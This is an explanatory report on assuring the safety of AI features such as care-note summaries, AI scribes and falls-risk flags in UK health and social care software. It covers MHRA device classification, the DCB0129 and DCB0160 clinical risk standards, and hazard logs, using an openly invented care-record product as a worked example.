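# Safety assurance for AI in health and social care: human review of AI output and lived-experience involvement in evaluation

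## AI features in health and care software, and what it means to assure them

An AI feature is a function inside health or care software whose output comes from a trained model, such as a summary of a care-home resident's notes or a warning that a patient may be getting worse. The software is usually familiar, such as an electronic patient record or a care-planning app, and the feature may arrive in a routine update. Assuring the feature means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. This covers the screen where the output appears, the person who reads it, what that person does next, and what happens when the output is wrong, as well as the model itself.

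Four in five care providers in England now use digital records, which serve almost 90 per cent of people who draw on care, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). But many providers are still exploring AI and have not put any into use, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026).

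### The kinds of AI feature

An AI scribe records a conversation and drafts a note from it. Kingston Council uses one called Magic Notes for care visits and staff supervision meetings, according to IMPACT's *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care*, a report on local discussion groups across the UK. The main argument for scribes is that they save time. News Anyway reports that an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63 per cent in a Swindon pilot. The average assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, and the write-up from 4 hours to 1.5. The combined time fell from 5.5 hours to 2, or 64 per cent, so the 63 per cent figure may include both. If it does, more than a quarter of the "administrative" time saved was time with the person being assessed.

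Time figures also don't measure what a draft omits. Suppose a woman mentions in passing that her grandson keeps her bank card. A note that covers her mobility and meals but omits the bank card would still read well, but the record would be missing a sign of possible financial abuse.

A record summary condenses existing notes, and people make mistakes in writing them too. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* explains that the information for a discharge summary, which tells a GP and a patient what happened in hospital, is scattered across notes, teams and systems, and that details are omitted or recorded incorrectly. An AI summary can fail in the same way. For example, it could omit a penicillin allergy, and the GP could then prescribe penicillin. Some products also draft a care plan from the record. The Department of Health and Social Care wants a member of care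 staff to review any such plan for accuracy, and concedes that there is little evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans.

Risk flags use records, wearable devices or room sensors to identify people who may fall, deteriorate or need admission to hospital. Sensor systems compare readings with a pattern and send an alert, though the Department of Health and Social Care describes them as having "the capability to think independently". The department also links to a case study in which an optical sensor cut falls by 84 per cent at a single care home. IMPACT records a more general concern that much of this kind of evidence is small in scale and tied to technology developers. The most obvious risk of harm is that a system fails to raise a flag. Night-time monitoring lets staff make fewer intrusive checks, which residents may welcome, but a resident whose fall the system misses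 can then lie on the floor until morning.

Diagnostic and treatment recommendations are more familiar from hospitals, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and scans. If the software misses a small tumour, the patient goes home reassured. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's regulator of health and adult social care, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that such misdiagnoses can be hard to spot, and that some are discovered only after someone has been harmed.

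Chatbots for service users answer questions, point people to local services or offer emotional support. Their output usually reaches the service user without going through a member of staff. The groups that IMPACT convened were particularly worried about young people who turn to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and about replies that mirror a person's bleak thoughts instead of challenging them.

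### The people and organisations involved

The manufacturer develops the software and is responsible for its design. The deploying organisation, which may be a hospital, a GP practice, a council or a care provider, puts it into use. England has a clinical risk management standard for each, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for deploying organisations. The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* places responsibility for clinical safety on both the supplier and the user organisation. This division makes sense because each has information the other lacks. For example, the manufacturer knows how its model handles a long record, and the deploying organisation knows who is on shift on a Sunday night. Under the standards, a clinical safety officer, who is a qualified clinician, oversees clinical risk management on each side.

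Frontline staff are the clinicians, social workers and care workers who use the AI output while giving care. Service users and unpaid carers, the relatives and friends who look after them, are affected by the results. They often know things that the record leaves out. For example, the notes may describe a man as "settled" when his daughter knows he has stopped talking to anyone.

CQC inspects care providers and does not assess or approve particular technologies, so a care home's good rating is not an assessment of its software. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to establish who is at fault. South Korea is developing an AI caregiver to watch over older and disabled people around the clock, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* considers who could be at fault if it misses warning signs in someone who lives alone. The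 developer may have released a defective system, the operator may have managed the service badly, or a care worker may have failed to respond. The project's published request for proposals does not divide liability between them. Song Moon-sun, a welfare researcher at Kangnam University, told the newspaper that older or disabled people would find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in the algorithm on their own.

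### How social care differs from a hospital

In a hospital, the person who reads an AI output is usually a doctor, a nurse or another registered professional. In a care home, it is often a care worker, who in England needs no clinical registration and may be an agency worker on a first shift. Social Work England regulates social workers, and Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* reminds them that the regulator's professional standards still apply when they use AI. A promise that "a professional checks the output" can therefore mean a check by a consultant radiologist or by a care worker who is new to the home.

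Hospital and care records also differ. A hospital record holds a lot of narrative, but also test results, drug doses and coded diagnoses against which a reader can check a summary. A care record is mostly prose. "Unsettled after lunch, refused tea, asked for her mother" might describe pain, an infection, dementia or a bad afternoon, so summarising it requires interpretation. This worried many of the councils and suppliers whose views are reported in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence. They distinguished transcription from inference, and feared that a finished note would not separate what the person said from what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. The briefing draws on six discussions with suppliers and sector partners and one session with 54 attendees, and states that this was not a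 formal research study. It is good evidence of what people in the sector worry about, but not of how often those problems occur.

Then there are the harms themselves. Some are physical, as in a hospital. Others are easy to miss if one is looking for injuries:

- *Lost dignity.* A summary calls a man "aggressive" because he once pushed away a stranger who was undressing him, and every new care worker meets the word before meeting the man. Dignity and respect have a regulation of their own among those that CQC enforces.
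- *A wrong eligibility decision.* Under the Care Act 2014 a council must assess a person's needs and arrange support if they meet the criteria. "Manages to wash" and "manages to wash, in pain, with her daughter holding her up" can lead to different decisions.
- *A missed safeguarding concern.* Safeguarding means protecting people from abuse and neglect, and its first signs are often a stray remark or a change of mood, exactly the sort of detail that a tidy summary loses.

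The person affected may also find it hard to object. People with advanced dementia may be unable to read the summary, let alone dispute it. Lacey's contributors asked whether AI tools should be used at all in assessing a person's mental capacity to make a decision.

### Hazards, controls and the safety case

Safety engineers use the words *hazard*, *harm* and *risk* in narrow senses. For example, a hypothetical digital care record summarises daily notes about care home residents. One resident has trouble swallowing, and a therapist has told staff to thicken her drinks. The *hazard*, a potential source of harm, is a handover summary that omits this instruction. The *harm* would be the resident choking after a care worker gives her unthickened tea. *Risk* combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity.

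Suppose a home with 40 residents produces one summary per resident per day, or 1,200 in a 30-day month. Suppose also that 12 of these omit an instruction about drinks, and that in one of the 12 cases the reader is new to the home and relies on the summary alone. About one resident a month then gets the wrong drink. A *risk control* is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or less severe. Here the manufacturer could copy the drinks instruction directly from the care plan to the top of the screen, so that it never passes through the model. Care plans can be out of date, however, so a resident might still get the wrong drink about once every ten months. The risk that remains after a control is the *residual risk*. Somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable, given that the worst outcome is death.

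Human review is also a risk control, and its effectiveness can be measured. If care workers check each summary against the notes and correct nine of the 12 omissions, their catch rate is 75 per cent; if they correct only three, it is 25 per cent. Stating that a human reviews every summary does not establish the catch rate, and it is not safe to assume a high one, because people tend to accept automated output they should have rejected, which is known as automation bias.

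The manufacturer records each hazard, with its causes, effects, controls and residual risks, in a *hazard log*. A *safety case* is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the invented product, the claim might be that its summaries are acceptably safe for shift handover in care homes with staff awake at night. If the product is moved into home care, where a worker visits alone and has no colleague to ask, the claim needs a new argument even though the software is identical.

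A safety case needs evidence that a feature has been both *verified*, meaning checked against its specification, and *validated*, meaning checked to work for its users in their setting. Developers sometimes confuse the two. Suppose the specification for an AI summary requires it to include every fall that staff enter on the incident form. Testers enter 200 falls, all 200 appear, and the feature passes verification. But in the care home, night staff write "found on floor by bed, no injury" in the daily notes and never open the form, so the summary omits the fall even though it meets its specification. To find this problem before it affects a resident, the manufacturer needs to validate the feature with the staff who write the notes and the residents whose care depends on them.

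### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Developers use "human in the loop" to describe at least three arrangements. In the first, design input, experts or users advise the developer while it builds the feature. In the second, output review, a person examines each output and can accept, change or reject it. In the third, organisational control, the manufacturer or deploying organisation monitors how the feature performs over time and can stop it.

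Articles from Nourish Care, a company that sells digital care records, between them cover design input, output review and organisational control. On design input, Nourish (2025) praises involving lived experience throughout the design of AI for social care, which it says "is known as keeping a 'human in the loop'". The same article also calls for output review, insisting that AI should suggest and not act, and that a falls-risk prediction should prompt a human review before anyone changes a care plan. Nourish's *Responsible AI* has both on one page, with a principle headed "Human in the loop at every stage (coproduction)" and a quotation from the chief executive, Nuno Almeida, who wants humans to check what the AI produces. Murray (2026), in *Governance and guardrails for AI in care*, uses the phrase for reviewers who accept, reject or escalate a suggestion. The same article recommends organisational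 controls, including regular sampling after release, an audit trail and an easy way to roll back an update.

Other terms shift in meaning in the same way. Nourish describes "human-in-the-loop validation with clinical experts" as human input into design, which is valuable but is not validation in the engineering sense. It also describes supervised learning as AI techniques blended with expert oversight. In machine learning, the term means only that a model trains on examples with known answers, and does not imply that experts oversee the model later. Co-production, in the strict sense, requires service users to share in the decisions. Nourish promises to "involve" people, which could mean sharing decisions with them or only asking them to fill in a feedback form.

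These articles are evidence of how one developer talks about its work. They don't report error rates or how often errors are caught, so a care home can't use them to judge whether a Nourish product is safe. Nourish isn't the only organisation to describe human review loosely. The groups in IMPACT's networks agreed strongly on having a "human in the loop", by which they meant oversight and accuracy checks. CQC defines human oversight as continuous monitoring and evaluation of AI outputs and processes. Lacey found that contributors widely supported the phrase "human in the loop" but then asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy service.

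The differences matter because each arrangement leaves different hazards unaddressed. With the invented care record, a carer who advised on the layout in March can't correct a summary that the model writes in November. A nurse who reviews every falls flag can dismiss false alarms, but her review doesn't cover residents the model failed to flag. Monitoring could reveal after a few months that the model keeps missing residents with Parkinson's disease, but by then some of them will have fallen. If the manufacturer adds a chatbot that answers residents at night, no one will check each reply before the resident reads it, even if the product is marketed as having a human in the loop.

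## Deciding which rules apply to an AI feature

A manufacturer has to write down what an AI feature is for, check that statement against the legal definition of a medical device, find the risk class if the feature is a device, and then check which health IT standards and procurement criteria apply. The order matters because each step uses the answer from the one before.

The examples that follow use an invented digital care record for care homes, into which staff type daily notes on a tablet. It has two AI features. One briefly summarises the last 24 hours of notes about a resident for shift handover. The other reads the notes, the incident forms and the medicines list, and flags residents at risk of falling. Different rules can apply to the two features even though they appear on the same screen, and the rules for the flag depend heavily on how the manufacturer describes it.

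### Writing the intended purpose

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under the law it enforces, a product's intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer gives for it on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material, including the website. MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* (2022) also counts app store descriptions and the company's social media, and treats a customer's testimonial as an implied claim by the manufacturer if the product literature repeats it. If the invented manufacturer's brochure quoted a daughter who said the falls flag "spotted Mum's infection before the GP did", the manufacturer would arguably have claimed that the flag detects infections.

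A good statement of intended purpose covers four elements, according to MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023): what the software does with its inputs, which people it is for, who uses it, and where. If the statement does not limit the population, MHRA assumes the largest possible one and expects evidence for all of it. MHRA's example is eye-disease software for "patients with diabetes" whose model was trained only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The corrected statement names the age range, the type of diabetes, the stage of eye disease, the trained optometrists who will use the software and the scanners it works with. It also commits the manufacturer to detecting at least 97 per cent of cases and correctly clearing at least 88 per cent of people without the disease. MHRA's rule of thumb is that an intended purpose should be testable,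 and a trial could prove this one wrong.

The purpose "Improves handover in care", by contrast, is hardly testable. A better purpose for the invented summary would be: "Summarises staff-written notes from the previous 24 hours, for care workers and nurses at shift handover in care homes for older people. The reader checks the summary against the notes before relying on it." This version excludes home care, and its last sentence makes a claim about staff behaviour that somebody could check.

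### Testing the purpose against the definition

UK device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. For an injury or handicap, the list omits prevention and adds compensation, according to the definition that the NHS reproduces for developers.

MHRA does not consider an electronic record that only replaces a paper file to be a device. The hypothetical summary does more, because a model chooses what to leave out, but it is probably still not a device if it condenses what staff wrote and adds nothing. In the closest official example, a tool drafts a discharge summary from the patient record for a clinician to edit, and MHRA places it outside device law. The comparison is imperfect because the reader in a care home may be a new care worker rather than a clinician. MHRA is lenient towards software that supplies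 reference information because healthcare professionals "ultimately rely on their own knowledge", and it warns that software which interprets data may be a device if the professional does not review the raw data. A manufacturer that sells to care homes would be wise to ask MHRA.

The falls flag is harder to classify. A broken hip is an injury, and the definition of a medical device does not mention prevention in relation to injuries. MHRA confirms that a claim to prevent injury does not make a product a device. *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain*, also from MHRA, likewise treats personal and home alarm systems as aids for daily living. However, software that indicates a particular patient's risk of developing a disease may well be a device, and MHRA lists "predicts" and "risk of" among the phrases that suggest a product is one. The flag is probably a device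 if the manufacturer connects it to a disease or to treatment.

The table applies this guidance to five possible descriptions of the invented product. The results are interpretations, and MHRA could disagree. Where the product would count as a device, the table also gives its expected risk class, from I (lowest risk) to III.

| Feature | What the manufacturer claims | Likely result in Great Britain | Reason |
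|---|---|---|---|
| Note summary | Summarises the last 24 hours of notes for staff to check | Not a device | It condenses existing information |
| Note summary | Summarises the notes and suggests causes, such as a urine infection | Device, probably Class IIa | It suggests a diagnosis |
| Falls flag | Shows which residents may need more help to avoid a fall | Probably not a device | Preventing injury is outside the definition |
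| Falls flag | Monitors residents' recovery after a hip fracture | Device, possibly Class I | It monitors an injury |
| Falls flag | Detects worsening Parkinson's disease from a resident's falls | Device, probably Class IIa | It supports a diagnosis |

All three falls flags could use the same model and miss the same number of residents. One reason to regulate them by purpose is that people would respond to them differently. A GP might change someone's medicines because of a flag that is meant to detect worsening Parkinson's, whereas a care worker might look in more often because of one about falls. But a resident whom the flag misses can break a hip under any of the three descriptions, and the manufacturer has duties under device law in only two of them.

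MHRA does not accept the disclaimer "this product is not a medical device" if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. It looks at how an objective observer would see the product. Participants in a February 2026 workshop, reported in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, thought that verbs such as "assess", "estimate" and "screen" tended to imply a medical purpose, although they agreed that single words don't settle whether a product is a medical device. Their views are not MHRA policy. The agency also accepts that it may be appropriate to mark only the modules of a complex system that meet the definition of a medical device. The invented manufacturer could get its Parkinson's flag certified and leave the care record and the summary outside device law.

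### Self-declaration and independent assessment

Manufacturers of most Class I software assess their own products, and no outside body examines their evidence before sale. The manufacturer checks that the product meets the law's essential requirements, declares that it does, registers with MHRA and applies the UKCA mark, the conformity mark for Great Britain. It must still monitor the product in use and report serious incidents to MHRA.

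From Class IIa upwards, an approved body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) has to certify the product. MHRA's guidance on intended purpose includes a hypothetical case that shows how this can expose gaps in the evidence. A manufacturer wants to sell software that helps GPs detect gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. The approved body finds that all the test images came from one specialist centre, where specialist radiographers used one type of scanner. More than 80 per cent of the patients were women, and all were aged 43 to 79. Nobody had tested whether GPs could use the software. The manufacturer has to run a clinical investigation with GPs and change the age range to 45 to 75, and the product reaches the market two years late. If the manufacturer could have declared the product Class I, it might have sold the software on the original evidence.

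For software, the boundary between Class I and Class IIa usually depends on whether the product allows "direct diagnosis". MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) says this covers products that provide decisive information for a diagnosis and products claimed to support a clinician in diagnosing. A tool that estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation, and is meant for clinicians to rely on when choosing treatment, would be Class IIa. A software device that meets none of the specific criteria is Class I by default.

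Class I registration records only the manufacturer's own declaration, but buyers can easily mistake it for a mark of quality. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that companies present it as one. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises on reform, found that self-declaration leaves limited understanding of the risks and benefits of many AI products, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

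### AI scribes since July 2026

AI scribes are hard to classify under this scheme because a summary of a consultation looks like clerical work but can shape what a doctor does next. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published nine worked examples. Five are not medical devices: tools that only transcribe a consultation, summarise it, sort its contents into structured lists, suggest clinical codes, or draft a letter or discharge summary. In all five, a clinician reviews the output. The limits are fairly tight. For instance, the coding tool may match a code to a condition someone named aloud, but may not deduce a condition nobody mentioned.

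The other four examples are devices. One offers "generated insights" that include possible diagnoses, and another suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results. A third files its own transcripts and orders tests with no clinician involved. The fourth does exactly what the exempt summariser does, and is a device only because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

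techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the ruling for its clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, arguing that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians calls scribes that summarise "inference machines" because they have to select what is important enough to include, and it finds it difficult to argue that they are not supporting decisions. The college also objects that similar tools could face different rules because of their marketing, which MHRA's own pair of identical summarisers confirms.

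MHRA in effect replies that a summary can be useful for a clinical decision without the software having a medical purpose. It compares a scribe with software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. This is a coherent reading of a definition based on intention, but it doesn't address the college's point about risk, because leaving a patient's chest pain out of a summary can make a doctor as likely to miss a heart attack as suggesting indigestion would.

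The ruling also conflicted with the NHS's own purchasing rules. In February, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) required Class I registration from every scribe supplier that wanted to join its national list, but on MHRA's reading, some of those products were not devices. Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* now requires registration "as applicable". After the MHRA guidance came out, however, the law firm Bird & Bird still advised in *Ambient scribing in the NHS* that suppliers would generally need device registration to be listed. A supplier would do well to get the current requirement in writing.

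### When the promise of review keeps a product outside device law

All of MHRA's non-device examples include human review, but review alone does not stop a tool from being a device. The tool that suggests diagnoses from test results is a device even though a clinician reviews its output. It is less clear whether removing review, with no other change, would make a tool a device. The tool in the example without review also orders tests, so that example does not show whether a scribe that only files its summaries unread would be a device.

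A manufacturer's promise that someone will check a summary tool's output helps to keep the tool outside device law, which then doesn't require anyone to find out whether the promise is kept. Participants in the MHRA workshop noted that the device regulations impose no post-market surveillance duties for products that are not devices. The invented summary would have the same legal status whether care workers caught 25 or 75 per cent of its errors. Participants also said that as clinicians learn that a scribe is usually right, they may stop comparing its notes with what they remember, so a more accurate tool may get less scrutiny.

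MHRA expects manufacturers of clinical calculators, such as software that works out a heart-disease risk score, to have tested whether the intended user can verify the calculation, according to CMS's *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*. The examples for scribes include no comparable expectation, although checking a calculation is much easier than noticing an omission in a fluent summary.

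In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and MHRA tell NHS boards that users of these products remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" output before anyone relies on it for care. NHS England adds that NHS organisations may be liable for claims arising from AI products because they cannot delegate their duty of care to a supplier. The Royal College of Physicians expects the burden to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts.

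The July ruling removed little scrutiny before sale, since most of these scribes would have been Class I at best and no outsider would have checked their evidence. But it frees manufacturers of exempt products from the legal duty to watch for problems and report serious incidents, which matters a good deal for errors that only show up after months of use. MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of invented content through design before they resort to warnings, but device law gives it little power over a manufacturer whose product is not a device.

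### Standards and procurement criteria that apply either way

NHS England reminds buyers that clinical safety requirements cover every digital product for use in the NHS, whether or not it is a medical device. The main requirements are two clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the product, including social care providers.

DCB0129 and DCB0160 are less binding than the word "standard" suggests. Under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, health and care bodies must "have regard" to them, which in public law means considering them properly and departing from them only for a good reason. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that changes to the Act now allow information standards to impose a stronger duty. Since 7 July 2025 that duty can be to comply, and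 since 5 February 2026 it can extend to IT suppliers. But the current versions of both standards date from 2018 and keep the "have regard" duty. NHS England says only that future versions are likely to use the new powers.

For now, a supplier's strongest reason to follow DCB0129 may therefore be commercial, because NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case. It also tells them to appoint a clinical safety officer and complete their own DCB0160 documents and data protection assessment. Users must approve output before anyone acts on it. The supplier must meet all the requirements even during a pilot, which may last no longer than four months. Otherwise, a pilot could put a product on a ward before its paperwork was ready.

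Suppliers can also apply to join the national registry of scribes, which had 30 suppliers in October 2026. According to NHS England's February notice, applicants submit evidence of benefit in the NHS, a document on performance and monitoring, prices, and a video of up to three minutes for each capability. The hub that runs the registry checks that each application is complete but does not test the product, so a listing shows only that the supplier has sent in the required documents. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that the local NHS organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making.

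One of those documents is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a form that NHS buyers use to check clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether systems can exchange data) and usability. NHS England revised it in February 2026, so a buyer should ask which version a supplier has completed. Like the DCB standards, it applies to products that are not devices. Buyers use it to request evidence of DCB0129 compliance, which gives them a practical way to enforce a standard that does not yet bind suppliers directly.

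Care homes have less guidance and evidence to rely on than the NHS. DTAC grew out of NHS purchasing, and the scribe registry shares its evidence with NHS buyers. Social care still has no general set of technology standards against which a home could compare a falls sensor, a care-planning tool and the invented record. A home manager can and should ask for a completed DTAC form and a DCB0129 safety case, but may have no staff who can judge them.

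### How the EU and the US draw the line

EU device law applies in Northern Ireland and to any manufacturer that sells in the EU. It puts software in Class IIa or higher if the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so manufacturers can self-declare fewer products than in Great Britain.

This also affects a product's status under the EU AI Act. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment. It also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not a device is involved, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus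 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The invented summary shows how the Act can cover software that device law does not. As a handover tool, it would probably not be high-risk. It could be high-risk if a public authority used it to help decide who qualifies for funded care, although it would still not be a medical device. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, so the manufacturer might argue that the summary only prepares for a human assessment, but the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

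Human review is a more explicit factor in US law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports a healthcare professional's decisions can fall outside device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, kept this condition when it reissued its guidance in January 2026.

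Meeting this condition depends on the design of the screen as well as the sales material. A nurse would have nothing to review if the invented flag showed only the words "high risk", but she could judge the reasons for herself if it showed two recent falls, a new sedative and the notes that recorded them. The exemption is also limited to software for healthcare professionals, so it would not cover a version that sent the flag straight to residents' families. The condition requires only that a nurse be able to review the reasons, so a manufacturer can meet it without showing how often nurses on a busy shift actually do.

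## Writing the hazard log and the safety case

DCB0129 and DCB0160 each have a specification, which sets requirements, and implementation guidance, which interprets them and suggests methods. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* lets each organisation decide how to meet the requirements. (NHS Digital ran the standards until it merged into NHS England in 2023.) Two hazard logs can therefore follow the same standard but differ widely in quality.

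### What DCB0129 requires of the manufacturer

The DCB0129 specification begins by requiring the manufacturer's top management to provide competent staff and enough resources, and to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician who has current professional registration and knows risk management. Engineers can do much of the analysis, but the officer has to approve the results.

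The manufacturer then writes a clinical risk management plan, which assigns the work and sets the levels of risk that the manufacturer will accept. It makes sense to set these levels early, because a team that has already seen the scores can choose limits that its product meets.

To identify hazards, the manufacturer defines what the product is for, who uses it and where, and then looks for ways it could harm a patient. The search covers normal use as well as faults, which suits AI features because a summariser can leave out an instruction even when it has no fault.

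Most of the techniques are organised ways of asking what could go wrong. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists six, including the structured what-if technique, in which a group works through a process asking "what if" and "how could". Another, SHARD, involves tracing information through a system using guide words such as omission, commission, late and incorrect. Applying these words to the invented summary suggests that the model could omit a swallowing problem, make one up, repeat last week's diet after a therapist has changed it, or attach the right diet to the wrong resident.

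NHS Digital warns that a team is unlikely to find the right hazards if it consults only engineers and safety specialists, and wants healthcare professionals to take part. In a care home, care workers often know the most about mealtimes, so a manufacturer that invited only registered professionals would miss much of that knowledge.

For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates severity and likelihood, combines them into a risk rating and compares the rating with the limits in its plan. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer chooses controls, checks whether they create new hazards, puts them in place and verifies that they work. If the residual risk is still too high and no practicable control remains, the manufacturer must judge whether the clinical benefit outweighs the risk.

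All of this goes into the hazard log, and the clinical safety case report presents the argument based on the log. Before release, the manufacturer reviews the whole file to confirm that it has met every requirement. After release, the manufacturer records safety incidents and repeats the analysis when it changes the product.

### The severity and likelihood matrix

NHS organisations commonly rate risk with a five-by-five matrix. The version below comes from *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a UK specification for exchanging health data.

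| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: certain or almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High: reasonably expected in most cases | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low: could occur, but usually will not | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low: negligible or nearly so | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A rating of 1 needs no further action. A rating of 2 is acceptable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A rating of 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. The organisation must remove the hazard or reduce the risk if the rating is 4 or 5.

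The severity levels depend on both the harm and the number of people it affects:

- *Catastrophic*: several people die, or suffer permanent life-changing harm or a severe injury without early recovery.
- *Major*: one person suffers any of those harms, or several people suffer severe psychological trauma or a severe injury with early recovery.
- *Considerable*: one person suffers severe trauma or a severe injury with early recovery, or several suffer significant trauma or slow-healing minor injuries.
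- *Significant*: one person suffers significant trauma or a slow-healing minor injury, or several suffer brief minor injuries or upset.
- *Minor*: one person suffers a brief minor injury, minor upset or inconvenience.

One resident's death is therefore "major", and it scores 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low, so a control that reduces the likelihood from medium to low can save lives without changing the score. Only a "very low" likelihood reduces the score to 2. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* advises suppliers to achieve a score of 2 or lower when they implement certain record standards.

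The definitions fit physical injury best. If a woman loses her home care because of a misleading summary, the loss might count as little more than "inconvenience" until she comes to harm. But a manufacturer can interpret the scale more broadly. In one published NHS safety case, the assessors included a person's experience of care among the consequences.

The same assessors rated the hazard of information missing from a record, which they accepted might very occasionally lead to a death. Where two combinations of severity and likelihood gave the same score, such as "major, very low" and "considerable, low", they generally recorded the one with the lower severity. A reader who sees only "considerable" may not realise that the hazard could cause a death.

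### A worked hazard: the missing swallowing difficulty

Suppose the invented care record is in use in 100 homes, each with 40 residents. In each home, about once a month, a summary omits a resident's swallowing difficulty and a new care worker who relies on it gives the resident unsuitable food. That makes 1,200 unsuitable servings a year. If one serving in 1,000 causes a fatal choking, there would be 1.2 deaths a year, or one every ten months.

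The matrix does not specify a period or a population, so the manufacturer has to define both in its plan. The invented plan counts deaths across all 100 homes. It defines "very high" as more than one a year, "high" as one every one to five years, "medium" as one every five to ten, "low" as one every ten to 50, and "very low" as anything rarer. A single home would expect one such death in 83 years, so a manager counting only that home could use the same bands and enter "very low" and a rating of 2, while the manufacturer enters "very high" and a rating of 5.

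The *Clinical Safety Case Report* for England's personalised care and support plan standard uses a hazard log with columns for causes, impact, initial rating, assumptions, mitigation and revised rating. The invented row has the same fields, listed vertically to fit the page.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The handover summary omits a resident's swallowing difficulty |
| Causes | The model drops the instruction; staff describe it in unusual words; the reader is new and relies on the summary alone |
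| Impact | A care worker serves unsuitable food, and the resident chokes and may die |
| Initial rating | Major, very high: 5 |
| Assumptions | 100 homes of 40 residents; one unsuitable serving in 1,000 is fatal |
| Controls | The four in the next table |
| Residual rating | Major, low: 3 |

The next table adds the controls one at a time and gives the running total after each. The test results, like the product, are invented.

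| Control | Evidence that it works | Unsuitable servings a year | One death expected every | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,200 | 10 months | 5 |
| The software copies the swallowing instruction from the care plan to the top of the screen | In tests, this prevents nine in ten | 120 | 8 years | 3 |
| If the notes mention swallowing and the care plan does not, the software withholds the summary and shows the notes | In tests, this stops half of the rest | 60 | 17 years | 3 |
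| A senior care worker checks each summary against the notes before handover | None yet | 60 | 17 years | 3 |
| Induction teaches new staff to confirm a resident's diet before serving food | Attendance records only | 60 | 17 years | 3 |

The manufacturer can't accept a rating of 3 yet, because a 3 is acceptable only if further risk reduction is impractical, and nobody has tried to measure how well the senior care worker's check works. If a trial in several homes found that the check caught 75 per cent of these omissions, 15 unsuitable servings a year would remain. The manufacturer would then expect one death every 67 years and could enter a likelihood of "very low" and a rating of 2. If the check caught only 25 per cent, 45 servings would remain, with one death expected every 22 years, and the rating would stay at 3, even though the log would describe the check in the same words, "staff will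 check".

The trial would also have to include the omissions that remain once the software copies most instructions from the care plan. These are harder to catch, such as advice that a therapist gave that morning and a care worker recorded in half a sentence. The manufacturer could infer little about them from a high catch rate on obvious mistakes.

The controls also create hazards, and each of these hazards needs its own row in the hazard log. For example, an outdated instruction looks more trustworthy at the top of the screen than further down in the notes. If the software withholds a summary ten minutes before breakfast, a hurried care worker may read nothing.

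The least well-supported figure in the example is the one death per 1,000 unsuitable servings, which a real manufacturer would probably have to estimate using clinical judgement. If the true figure were one in 100, there would still be a death about every 20 months with the first two controls in place, and the rating would be 4. A good hazard log makes such an assumption easy to find and records who made it.

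### The order of controls, and where human review falls

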